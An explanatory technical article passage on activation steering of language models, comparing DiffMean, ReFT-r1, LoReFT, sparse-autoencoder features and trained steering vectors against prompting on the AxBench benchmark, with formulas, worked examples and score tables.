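# Steering methods built to match prompting: rank-one fine-tuning, preference objectives, hypernetworks and feature selection

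## Steering, prompting and the benchmark that measures the gap

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the user's text or the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. A developer might steer a model towards a topic, a tone or a habit such as refusing certain requests. Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to do this. Prompting adds a written instruction to the model's input, while fine-tuning adjusts the weights by training the model further on examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for preferring steering. Steering tends to need less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and adds little computation when the model runs.

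In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) suspected that steering could bring out abilities that no prompt can. They imagined a model that had learned to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly. Nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so perhaps no prompt would make it write eloquent mathematics, but editing its activations might switch on both abilities at once. Steering also did better than prompting in one of their tests. On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the measured toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompting baseline reused from earlier work raised it to 0.200.

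Until 2025, nobody had compared the rival methods on one large common test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced such a test and reported that prompting did better than every steering method tried, with fine-tuning second. It also introduced ReFT-r1, a one-direction form of fine-tuning, which did worse than prompting too. Much of the later work on steering has tried to close the gap, including by training on pairs of better and worse answers, using networks that generate a steering vector from a description, and finding new ways to pick features from sparse autoencoders. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a steering method that scored above prompting on two of the benchmark's four datasets. Some months later, however, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reported that prompting was still the strongest method in its own AxBench tests.

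### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that makes steering easy to understand. Each token's position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer computes its output from the stream, including what earlier layers have added, and adds that output to the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

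Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Call the residual stream at some chosen layer h. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a direction of the same length as h, and α is the steering factor, a single number that sets how strong the push is. With α at zero the model behaves as usual. As α grows, every later layer reads a vector that lies further and further along v. In a model whose stream has 2,000 dimensions the whole intervention amounts to 2,000 numbers and one multiplier.

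Turner and colleagues computed v from a pair of contrasting prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the second set from the first. Adding this difference turned a continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of affection. They call the multiplier an injection coefficient and note that it is usually below 15. A wedding vector built the same way made GPT-2-XL, an older model, use wedding words in more than 90% of its continuations at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

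A single pair of prompts carries a lot of accident with it: the two differ in length, grammar and much else besides the concept. Averaging over many texts removes most of this. The result is the method that AxBench calls DiffMean, for difference in means, and Wu and colleagues trace it to Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They recorded the model's activations on statements of both kinds, averaged the vectors for the true statements to get μ⁺ and those for the false statements to get μ⁻, and took

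v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and texts about weddings averaged (5, 2) while other texts averaged (1, 2). DiffMean would be (4, 0), because the second coordinate is the same in both groups and cancels out. The method requires no training, only two averages and a subtraction. However, the vector includes any consistent difference between the two sets of texts, so if every wedding text is also cheerful, some cheerfulness ends up in the vector.

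A trained classifier does not always find a better direction than the difference in means, and Marks and Tegmark explain why. Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups. If a second feature varies along a direction that overlaps with the concept's, the classifier tilts away from that feature, which helps it sort the examples but moves its direction off the concept. In their experiments, the difference in means generalised about as well as other probes, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's output.

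### LoRA, LoReFT and sparse autoencoders

Two of the methods that AxBench sets beside steering are forms of fine-tuning. Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) proposed a cheaper substitute, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. With LoRA the output becomes

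y = Wx + BAx

where A is a matrix with only r rows and B a matrix with only r columns, r being a small number called the rank. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 it holds four million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 hold 16,000 between them. On GPT-3, *LoRA* counts 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning needs. Training usually starts with B at zero, so that the addition has no effect at first, and afterwards one can fold BA into W and run the model at no extra cost, as *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, points out.

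LoReFT, from *ReFT* (2024), leaves the weights entirely alone and trains an edit to the residual stream. In the notation of *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), slightly rearranged, the edit is

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has r rows of unit length, at right angles to each other, which span a small subspace of the stream. W is a small trained matrix of the same shape as R, unrelated to the weight matrix above. Rh gives the r coordinates of h within the subspace, and Wh + b gives the coordinates that should replace them. Rᵀ maps the difference back into the stream, so the edit sets the coordinates within the subspace to exactly Wh + b and leaves everything outside it unchanged. Because LoReFT's edit depends on h, it can adapt more to the current sentence than a steering vector, which adds the same αv whatever the model is processing. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*,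 AxBench uses LoReFT at rank 4.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, began as a tool for looking inside models. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

The directions d are called features. The numbers a measure how active each feature is, and for any given token nearly all of them are zero. Training needs no labels because the network only has to reproduce h using few features at a time. Another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "references to weddings", based on passages where the feature is strongly active. To steer with an SAE, one finds the feature whose label fits the concept and uses its direction d as v. One SAE supplies thousands of labeled candidate steering vectors without anyone having to collect examples of each concept.

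### How AxBench tests a method

AxBench takes its concepts from the feature labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its main datasets, called Concept500, hold 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. If anything, this choice favours SAEs, because every concept is guaranteed to have a feature whose label names it.

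The other methods need examples, so a language model writes 144 training examples for each concept, some with the concept and some without. Generating the data costs less than one cent per concept, according to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository. All the methods that learn from examples use the same ones, which removes one common reason why results in different papers are hard to compare.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues draw ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of typical requests to chat models. The instructions are unrelated to the concept. For example, the model might have to explain how to change a bicycle tyre while a vector steers it towards weddings. It writes up to 128 tokens per answer at each of 14 steering factors, because the best factor isn't known in advance. Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the factor with the best result, and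 the other five are used to calculate the method's reported score. Without this split, a method could score higher by chance, because its factor would be the best of 14 on the same instructions used for scoring. With 500 concepts in a setting, each score AxBench reports for that setting is based on about 2,500 answers.

A language model judges each answer and gives it three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating measures whether the concept appears in the answer, the instruction rating measures whether the answer addresses what the user asked, and the fluency rating measures whether it reads as normal text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) observes that the instruction and fluency ratings are AxBench's only measures of steering's side effects.

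The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, that is, three divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For an answer rated 2, 2 and 1, the reciprocals are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 2, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5. For ratings of 2, 2 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, but the harmonic mean approaches 0 as any rating does, so the score is 0. An ordinary average would put the two answers much closer together, at 1.67 and 1.33.

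The invented ratings below illustrate the effect on steering as the factor of a wedding vector rises. They are for the request about the bicycle tyre.

| Steering factor | What the model writes | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Normal advice on tyres | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Moderate | Advice on tyres with a passing mention of a wedding | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
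| Strong | Clumsy talk of weddings, with some advice on tyres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Too strong | The word "wedding" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

A vector that is too strong gets full marks for the concept but loses all the others, so it scores no better than one that does nothing. A method can do well only if some steering factor in between makes the concept appear without ruining the answer. Under an arithmetic mean, an unsteered model would still get 1.33 points.

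Under this rule, with ratings of 0, 1 and 2, a single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a method averages 0.25, at least three quarters of its answers must have received a 0 on at least one of the three ratings.

### The prompting baseline

The prompt that steering has to beat is fairly ordinary. For each concept Wu and colleagues have another language model write an instruction telling the target model to bring the concept into its answers, and they place this text in front of the user's request. Nothing touches the activations. For the wedding concept such an instruction might read:

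> Include references to weddings in your answer, such as ceremonies, vows, guests or receptions. Work them in naturally, and still answer the question.

The request about the tyre then follows. This made-up example shows why the prompting baseline is strong. Two sentences of prompt can cover everything the judge will rate, and an instruction-tuned model has been trained extensively to reconcile such demands. It can, for example, open with the bride's car getting a puncture on the way to the church and then explain how to fix one. A steering vector conveys at most the first sentence of the instruction. Nothing in v corresponds to "make sure that you still answer the question", so the only way to protect the user's request is to choose a factor low enough to leave it intact.

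Prompting also has no steering factor, and so needs none of the search over 14 strengths.

### The starting scores

Averaged over the four settings, prompting scored 0.894 out of a possible 2. The fine-tuning methods came next, with 0.741 for LoReFT and 0.615 for LoRA. DiffMean scored 0.239 and the SAE features 0.165. The leaderboard in the benchmark's repository lists the scores by setting and includes three other simple methods for finding a direction. The first is a linear probe, the trained classifier that Marks and Tegmark warned about. The second, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which activations vary most. The third, linear artificial tomography (LAT), does much the same with the differences between pairs of activations.

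| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

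DiffMean is clearly the best of the simple directions, and its lead over the linear probe fits what Marks and Tegmark had found with true and false statements. It is still weak in absolute terms, since by the arithmetic above at least 76% of its answers scored zero, even after a search for the best factor. The second half of the benchmark tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text, and there Wu and colleagues found DiffMean among the best performers. A direction can evidently be good at detecting a concept but poor at getting the model to express it.

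The SAE result drew the most attention. SAEs, a much-discussed technique, scored below a method that subtracts one average from another, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal and report SAE scores close to LoRA's when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features.

AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT also works by editing activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its score of 0.741 suggests that intervening on the residual stream can be effective. Unlike DiffMean, LoReFT is trained on examples of the desired output, and its edit has several dimensions and adapts to the context. Comparing LoReFT with DiffMean cannot show how much of LoReFT's advantage comes from the training and how much from the more flexible edit. ReFT-r1, which is also trained but edits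 along a single direction, scored between the two at 0.543.

Model size made a large difference to prompting and almost none to the simple directions. Prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B, while DiffMean averaged 0.24 on both and the SAE features stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. The gap between DiffMean and prompting grew from 0.48 points to 0.83. The likely explanation is that the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not a fixed vector. For DiffMean, the choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of model, and the earlier layer scored nearly twice as high as the later one in both models. Prompting does not act at any particular layer. It has four scores in the table only because each setting has its own list of concepts, and its two scores within each model are nearly equal.

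## Rank-one representation fine-tuning

Stanford NLP, the research group behind AxBench, included its own method in the benchmark, ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation fine-tuning). ReFT-r1 trains a single direction w for each concept and uses it for both of the benchmark's tasks, detecting the concept in a text and steering the model towards it. "Rank-one" means that the method edits one dimension of the residual stream, compared with the four that LoReFT edits at each layer where it acts. After training, ReFT-r1 steers exactly as DiffMean does, by adding a fixed vector at every token. Unlike DiffMean, it finds the vector by adjusting w step by step until adding it makes the model more likely to write example answers that contain the concept.

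The comparison of LoReFT with DiffMean left open how much of LoReFT's lead comes from training and how much from its more flexible edit. ReFT-r1 helps answer this because it keeps the training but gives up most of the flexibility. Its average of 0.543 is 0.304 points above DiffMean's, and LoReFT's is 0.502 points above, so a single trained direction recovers about three fifths of the lead.

### Training one direction for two tasks

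During training, an example text passes through the model up to the chosen layer, where each token i has an activation hᵢ. ReFT-r1 gives each token a detection value:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

The dot product hᵢ · w multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the results. If w has length 1, this number is the projection of the activation hᵢ onto w, or how far the activation extends in that direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

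The method then averages the k largest detection values in the text, where k is a small number fixed in advance, and adds that average times w to every token:

s = (sum of the k largest aᵢ) / k

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + s·w

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, w = (0.6, 0.8), k = 2, and each word of "Invite the bride home" is one token. The calculation below uses invented activations.

| Token | Activation | Projection on w | Detection value | Activation after the edit |
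|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | (4.1, 3.8) |
| the | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | (6.1, −0.2) |
| bride | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | (5.1, 6.8) |
| home | (1, −2) | −1 | 0 | (3.1, 0.8) |

The two largest detection values are 5 and 2. Their average is 3.5, so every token receives 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 2.8). The words "the" and "home" receive the same vector as "bride", although their detection values are zero.

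The average covers only the k largest values because the labels don't show which words carry the concept. Stanford NLP describes ReFT-r1 as weakly supervised, meaning that the training data only mark whether a whole text contains the concept. Most words in a text about weddings have nothing to do with weddings, so an average over all of them would shrink as the text got longer. The k largest values depend on the few tokens where the concept is most visible.

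Training looks for the w that minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, with the edit) + λ Σ aᵢ

In the first sum, x is the instruction and yⱼ is the j-th token of the example answer. This is the language-modelling objective, the same kind of loss that developers use to train language models, except that here the model's weights stay fixed and only w changes. Suppose the example answer continues with "bride" at a point where the unedited model gives that word a probability of 0.001. The word then contributes −log 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. If the edit raises the probability to 0.05, the contribution falls to about 3.0. Training adjusts w to lower the loss across the example answers.

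The second sum is an L1 penalty on the tokens outside the top k, weighted by a fixed number λ. In the example it's zero, because "the" and "home" both have detection values of zero. If "the" had a projection of 1.5 instead, the model would still receive (2.1, 2.8) at every token, but the loss would rise by 1.5λ, and the next training step would turn w slightly away from the activation of "the". The penalty therefore favours directions with high values on a few tokens and zero on the rest, which is useful for detection.

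The penalty is not the only part of the loss that affects detection. Let g be the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to the added vector, that is, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. Let h̄ be the average activation of the k top tokens. As long as their detection values are positive, s equals h̄ · w, and differentiating s·w gives the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to w:

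s·g + (g · w)·h̄

Training moves w in the direction opposite to the gradient. The term s·g turns w towards whatever addition makes the example answer more probable. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to AxBench, shows in an appendix that the gradient for a plain steering vector has only a term of this kind. The term (g · w)·h̄ exists because the strength of ReFT-r1's push depends on the text. If a stronger push along w would lower the loss, g · w is negative, and the step moves w towards h̄. The top k tokens then get higher detection values, which strengthens the push. The language-modelling objective therefore trains detection too, provided that the top k tokens are the concept's tokens.

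### Strength at test time

The training rule would hardly work for steering a real conversation, because it sets the steering strength by how much of the concept the text already contains. Suppose someone wants to steer a model towards weddings as it answers a request for help with a bicycle tyre. All the detection values would be close to zero, so ReFT-r1 would add almost nothing.

At test time, AxBench therefore drops the top-k average. It takes the largest detection value that w produces for the concept, here called m, and multiplies it by the steering factor α:

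hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α·m·w

*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), which uses ReFT-r1 as its main point of comparison, restates the same rule. Since α, m and w are fixed before the model starts generating text, this is an ordinary steering vector, with m·w in place of v. Multiplying by m gives the factor α a similar meaning for every concept. Detection values may peak at 5 for one concept and 80 for another, but in both cases a factor of 1 means a push as large as the concept's strongest natural occurrence.

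If 5 were the largest value for the wedding concept in the example above, m would be 5, and a factor of 0.7 would add 0.7 × 5 × w = 3.5w, the same amount as in training. Because an average of the k largest values can't exceed the largest one, a factor above 1 adds a larger multiple of w than the model ever received in training, provided that m comes from the same texts.

### A good detector can be a poor steering vector

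AxBench includes two methods related to ReFT-r1, each of which keeps about half of its training procedure. The linear probe is trained only to detect a concept, without using the model's output. It projects every activation on a direction, converts the result into a probability that the text contains the concept, and adjusts the direction to bring these probabilities closer to the labels. The supervised steering vector, which is trained only for steering, adds w to the activation at every token and adjusts w to make the example answers more probable. It uses no detection values and no penalty.

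The benchmark measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe (0.940) and ReFT-r1 (0.938) detect concepts almost equally well, but ReFT-r1 is much better at steering, scoring 0.543 compared with the probe's 0.098.

Two directions can detect a concept equally well but steer differently. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the concept appears in the first coordinate, and the third coordinate is always zero. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) then rank all texts in the same order and have identical AUROC, because the third coordinate adds nothing to either dot product. When used for steering, (1, 0, 0) adds only the concept, while (0.6, 0, 0.8) puts most of its length into a coordinate that ordinary text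 never uses, and later layers may react to that in many different ways. Detection data can't rule out such a direction, because detection depends only on how w lines up with activations that occur in practice, while steering also depends on what later layers do with the result. Real activations are less tidy, but a linear probe trained on them can still include components that have little effect on detection, in addition to the tilt away from overlapping features that Marks and Tegmark described.

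In an appendix to the AxBench paper, Stanford NLP reports similar evidence from directions produced by a generator instead of trained separately. These directions still detected their concepts but lost much of their ability to steer. An SAE feature or probe that reliably detects a concept is therefore just a candidate for steering, and only a steering test can show whether it works.

### Joint training as an explanation

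Stanford NLP suggests that ReFT-r1's results come mainly from learning detection and steering together. The steering scores of two related methods seem to support this. Training only for detection gives a score of 0.098, and training only for steering gives an even lower one, 0.026. ReFT-r1, which is trained for both, scores 0.543.

But the 0.026 is suspiciously low, because a method trained to make a model write about a concept scored far below DiffMean, which involves no training. Stanford NLP links the result to the constraint that the vector w must have length 1. This hardly matters for a probe, since lengthening w doesn't change the order in which it ranks texts, but it matters a great deal for a vector that is added directly to the stream during training. If an activation has length 100, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to it turns it by about 0.6 degrees. No direction can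 change the model's answers much with so small a push, so training can achieve little.

The steering factor lengthens the vector at test time, but training has already fixed its direction, which may be wrong for a longer vector. When w is very short, it changes the loss by approximately g · w, so the direction that lowers the loss most is opposite to the gradient g. A vector a hundred times longer moves the stream into a region where the gradient may be different. In ReFT-r1, the multiplier s avoids this problem because it turns even a w of length 1 into a long vector when the detection values are large. Training can then test w at a strength that meaningfully changes the output.

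The supervised steering vector therefore lacks both ReFT-r1's detection objective and its way of applying a strong push in training, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible for the difference. According to an appendix of the AxBench paper, the researchers also chose the training settings for every method that learns a direction per concept by how well it detected concepts, even for the vector that was only meant to steer. Even ReFT-r1's score of 0.543 may be lower than it would have been with settings chosen for steering.

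A later result counts more directly against the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a plain vector with the language-modelling objective and no detection term, at varying strengths and with hyperparameters chosen for steering. It averaged 0.650 and beat ReFT-r1 in all four settings, so learning to detect is evidently not necessary for learning to steer. Learning to detect might still help if everything else were equal, since the later vector differs from ReFT-r1 in more than the missing detection term. Joint training clearly does provide one direction that performs well at both tasks, which is convenient for monitoring and steering a concept with the same vector.

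### Scores by model and layer

Results differ greatly between the four settings, which the average does not show. The table compares ReFT-r1 with DiffMean and prompting, and its last column gives ReFT-r1's score as a percentage of prompting's.

| Setting | DiffMean | ReFT-r1 | Gain over DiffMean | Prompting | ReFT-r1 / prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.336 | 0.698 | 91% |
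| 2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.331 | 0.731 | 70% |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 0.308 | 1.075 | 59% |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 1.072 | 37% |

ReFT-r1 comes close to prompting only at layer 10 of the 2B model. On the 9B model, it falls well short at both layers. At the better layer of each model, ReFT-r1 scores about the same (0.633 on 2B and 0.630 on 9B), while prompting improves with model size. The near-tie on the 2B model is therefore largely due to prompting being weaker there, and ReFT-r1 would probably fall further behind on models that follow instructions better.

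ReFT-r1's gain over DiffMean is fairly steady, at 0.31 to 0.34 points in three settings and 0.24 in the fourth. Both methods score lower at the later layer. On the 2B model, DiffMean drops by 0.119 points and ReFT-r1 by 0.124. On the 9B model, DiffMean drops by 0.164 and ReFT-r1 by 0.229. Most of the drop must therefore come from something the two methods share, probably the layer where they act.

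A likely reason is that fewer layers process a vector added late. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. After layer 10, more than half of them can still combine the concept with the user's request, for example by working a wedding into an explanation of how to mend a tyre. After layer 20, only a few remain, and the residual stream already largely determines the next word. Adding the vector there may do little more than make wedding words more likely everywhere, whether or not they fit. The 9B model has 42 layers, so layer 31 is similarly close to its end.

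Harder concept lists probably don't explain the drop at the later layers, because prompting scores nearly the same on both lists for each model. LoReFT doesn't drop much either, scoring 0.701 and 0.722 on the 2B model and 0.777 and 0.764 on the 9B. It acts at four layers in every setting, so it never depends on a single late layer. Wu and colleagues later trained steering vectors at many layers of two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, and again found that the choice of layer made a drastic difference.

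AxBench also reports how often each method beat the SAE features. The latest version, from March 2025, lists 81.8% for ReFT-r1 in its results table but still has 88.0% in the text. The table is probably more reliable, because authors can easily overlook a number in the text when they recalculate their results. On either figure, ReFT-r1 won the great majority of its comparisons with the SAEs.

Beating an SAE feature is a modest achievement at these scores, though. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543, which means at least 46% of its answers scored zero.

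### A dictionary of 16,000 directions

Stanford NLP also trained ReFT-r1 for about 16,000 concepts, to match the number of directions that a single SAE supplies, and released the resulting dictionary of directions with a DiffMean counterpart. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models, hosts the ReFT-r1 directions for layer 20 of *Gemma-2-2B-IT* and Stanford NLP's directions for layer 20 of the 9B model.

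An SAE's features get their labels only after training, and the labels are sometimes wrong. Each vector in the ReFT-r1 dictionary is instead trained to match a label chosen beforehand, so the vector for "references to weddings" was trained on wedding examples. The dictionary still covers only concepts that appear among the SAE labels.

For a concept outside the list, a developer has to generate new examples and train a new direction. Sun and colleagues found that this takes about the same amount of computation for each concept, however many the developer has already trained, so training the first 16,000 doesn't reduce the computation needed for the next.

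## Setting the strength of a steering vector

A steering direction needs a strength, whether it comes from the ReFT-r1 dictionary or has just been trained. AxBench tries 14 steering factors for every concept because no single value suits them all. In its plots, the instruction rating fell steadily for every method as the factor rose, so each increase in strength made the answers less relevant. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layer of each model, but mostly kept rising at the later layer.

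The likely reason is again the number of layers remaining after the push. A very large push at layer 10 of the 2B model disturbs every later layer, and the output can degenerate until even the concept is unrecognisable. After a push at layer 20, the concept's words still appear in the output.

Plotting concept rating against instruction rating for different factors gives each method a curve. Changing the factor moves a method along its curve, but shifting the curve requires a different direction. In all four settings, ReFT-r1 reached the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating, so a finer search for DiffMean's factor would not have brought DiffMean level with ReFT-r1.

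### Why one factor has different effects

The effect of a steering vector depends on the length of the activation it is added to. Gemma models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a layer's input depends only on the stream's direction. The table shows how far adding a steering vector of length 25 turns an activation at right angles to it.

| Length of the activation | Factor 2 | Factor 8 | Factor 20 |
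|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14° | 45° | 68° |
| 2,000 | 1.4° | 5.7° | 14° |

A factor of 20 overwhelms the shorter activation but only moderately changes the longer one. Activation lengths differ between layers and between models, so a factor that works well in one may not work in another. Wu and colleagues used factors ten times as large for Gemma-3 as for Gemma-2.

### Drawing the factor at random in training

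Earlier methods set the factor only after training. AxBench's supervised steering vector, for example, trained with a factor of 1 throughout. Wu and colleagues introduced factor sampling, which draws a new factor from a fixed list at every training step:

h′ = h + αw, with α drawn from {2, 4, 6, … , 20}

Each training step adjusts the steering vector w to lower the loss at a strength taken from a list. For Gemma-3, the list runs from 20 to 200 in increments of 20. The test lists add four higher strengths, up to 50 for Gemma-2 and 400 for Gemma-3.

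The lists of factors were chosen to fit the activations. The trained vectors had lengths of about 20 to 30, so multiplying them by factors from 2 to 20 gives lengths between 40 and 600, roughly the typical length of a Gemma-2 activation.

A rough calculation shows why training alone might not make the steering vector w long enough. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, changes each coordinate by at most about the learning rate per step, which was 0.04 for the plain vector on this model. One step can therefore move w by no more than about 0.04 × √2304 ≈ 1.9. Training made six passes through 72 examples in batches of 12, or 36 steps, and the learning rate fell linearly to zero. In total, w could move a distance of about 35, far less than the hundreds needed to steer strongly, and multiplying it by α makes up the difference.

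A fixed factor of 10 would also supply it. With random factors, a single direction must also lower the loss under both weak and strong pushes, so training can't fit it to just one strength. The strong pushes count for more because the gradient for w is α times the gradient for the added vector. Wu and colleagues report a comparison only between runs with and without sampling, so it's unclear how much the randomness itself contributes.

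That comparison used the runs from their search for training settings. For each combination of method and objective, they tried 72 settings on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models, scoring each on a development set of three concepts. The scores varied far less from run to run with sampled factors. They show this in a chart but give no figure for the reduction. A smaller spread means fewer settings fail, so a small search is more likely to find a good one, though the best setting doesn't necessarily score higher.

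### What a plain vector can do

Wu and colleagues used factor sampling and the ordinary language-modelling objective, with no detection term, to train the plain vector that beat ReFT-r1. They trained it only on examples that contain the concept. The table compares it with prompting and two of AxBench's original methods.

| Setting | Supervised vector, factor 1 | ReFT-r1 | Plain vector, sampled factors | Prompting |
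|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.072 | 0.633 | 0.663 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.001 | 0.509 | 0.568 | 0.731 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.024 | 0.630 | 0.788 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 1.072 |

The plain vector outscores ReFT-r1 by 0.03 and 0.06 points on the 2B model, and by 0.16 and 0.18 on the 9B. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it also exceeds LoReFT's original score of 0.777, although LoReFT edits four dimensions at each of four layers. Much of the improvement over the 2025 steering scores therefore came before anyone changed the training objective.

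Factor sampling may not explain the whole jump from 0.072 to 0.663, because the two scores come from different papers and the training settings also differ. Only Wu and colleagues chose their settings by steering score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists the lower score as the same vector with a "fixed unit factor", which makes the factor seem to be the only difference.

A third difference is that AxBench holds ReFT-r1's direction to length 1 but lets the plain supervised vector take any length. A length limit therefore can't explain the plain vector's average of 0.026. Training with a factor of 1 may have had much the same effect as a length limit, if the vector grew too slowly to become useful.

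No experiment separates the effects of factor sampling, tuning for steering and dropping the limit on length. However, Wu and colleagues also retrained LoRA and LoReFT with sampled factors and a new search for settings. With the language-modelling objective, LoRA's average rose only from 0.615 to 0.640 and LoReFT's from 0.741 to 0.751. More careful tuning evidently doesn't improve every method by a large amount, so the plain vector probably had a problem of its own. The most likely candidate is the strength of the push in training.

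### Varying the strength from token to token

A fixed vector steers with the same strength at every token, including those where the concept doesn't belong. For example, if a model is steered towards weddings while explaining how to mend a tyre, one mention of a wedding might be enough. Wu and colleagues suspected that constant steering was lowering the instruction and fluency ratings, and tried several ways of varying its strength.

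Two of these methods learned a gate that set a separate factor for each token. One added a small trained layer that computed the factor from the token's activation, and the other learned to pick it from a short list. Neither improved the scores noticeably, and both made training and steering slower.

Wu and colleagues also tried schedules that needed little extra computation. In some, they steered only at certain steps of the answer or stopped after a set number of steps. In others, they changed the strength gradually along a straight line or a cosine curve. They also tried using a probe to measure the concept's strength and steering only while it was below a threshold. A few variants helped slightly, such as adding random noise to the direction in both training and testing, but the overall gains were negligible. They describe these trials as exploratory and give no scores, so the results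 are weak evidence against other forms of gating.

### Learning the factor with the vector

Factor sampling still requires a search for the final factor at test time. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, from May 2026, removes that search by training the factor α and the direction v together. Each training step updates both using the gradient of the loss, and steering then uses the trained value of α. This gives each concept its own factor without the need to generate and judge answers at 14 strengths.

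Mathematically, α is redundant, since a single vector could equal any product αv. What it changes is the speed of learning. If one step changes the factor by Δα and the direction by Δv, the added vector changes by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

The first term comes from changing the factor alone, the second from changing the direction alone and the third from changing both. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* analyses how these terms behave as n, the number of dimensions in the stream, becomes very large. If any term shrank towards zero, part of the training would stall, and if any grew without limit, training would become unstable. All three stay at a useful size if the two learning rates multiply to a constant and neither parameter starts too large for its learning rate.

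Many solutions satisfy this condition. The paper uses one in which the coordinates of v start at about 1/√n and α starts at β√n, where β is a constant found by search. The learning rate for v should then shrink in proportion to 1/√n as models get wider, and the rate for α should grow in proportion to √n.

For Gemma-2-2B, √n is 48. The search gave β = 2 for a vector trained with the language-modelling objective and applied at every token, so α starts at 2 × 48 = 96 and v has length about 1. With a learning rate of 0.04 for v, the first step can move αv by about 96 × 0.04 × 48 ≈ 184, compared with about 1.9 for a vector trained without the factor α.

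The theory predicts how the settings should scale with n but doesn't give actual values, and the results were highly sensitive to these settings. In tests with ten concepts per model, the best concept ratings required β above 1 and a higher learning rate for the factor than for the direction. The search chose learning rates for the factor ranging from 0.01 to 20, depending on the model, the objective and the tokens edited. A developer moving to a new model would apparently still need to run a search, but only once for all the concepts.

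### Editing only the prompt

The same paper also describes a prompt-only steering vector, which adds αv to a few tokens of the user's prompt and to none of the generated tokens.

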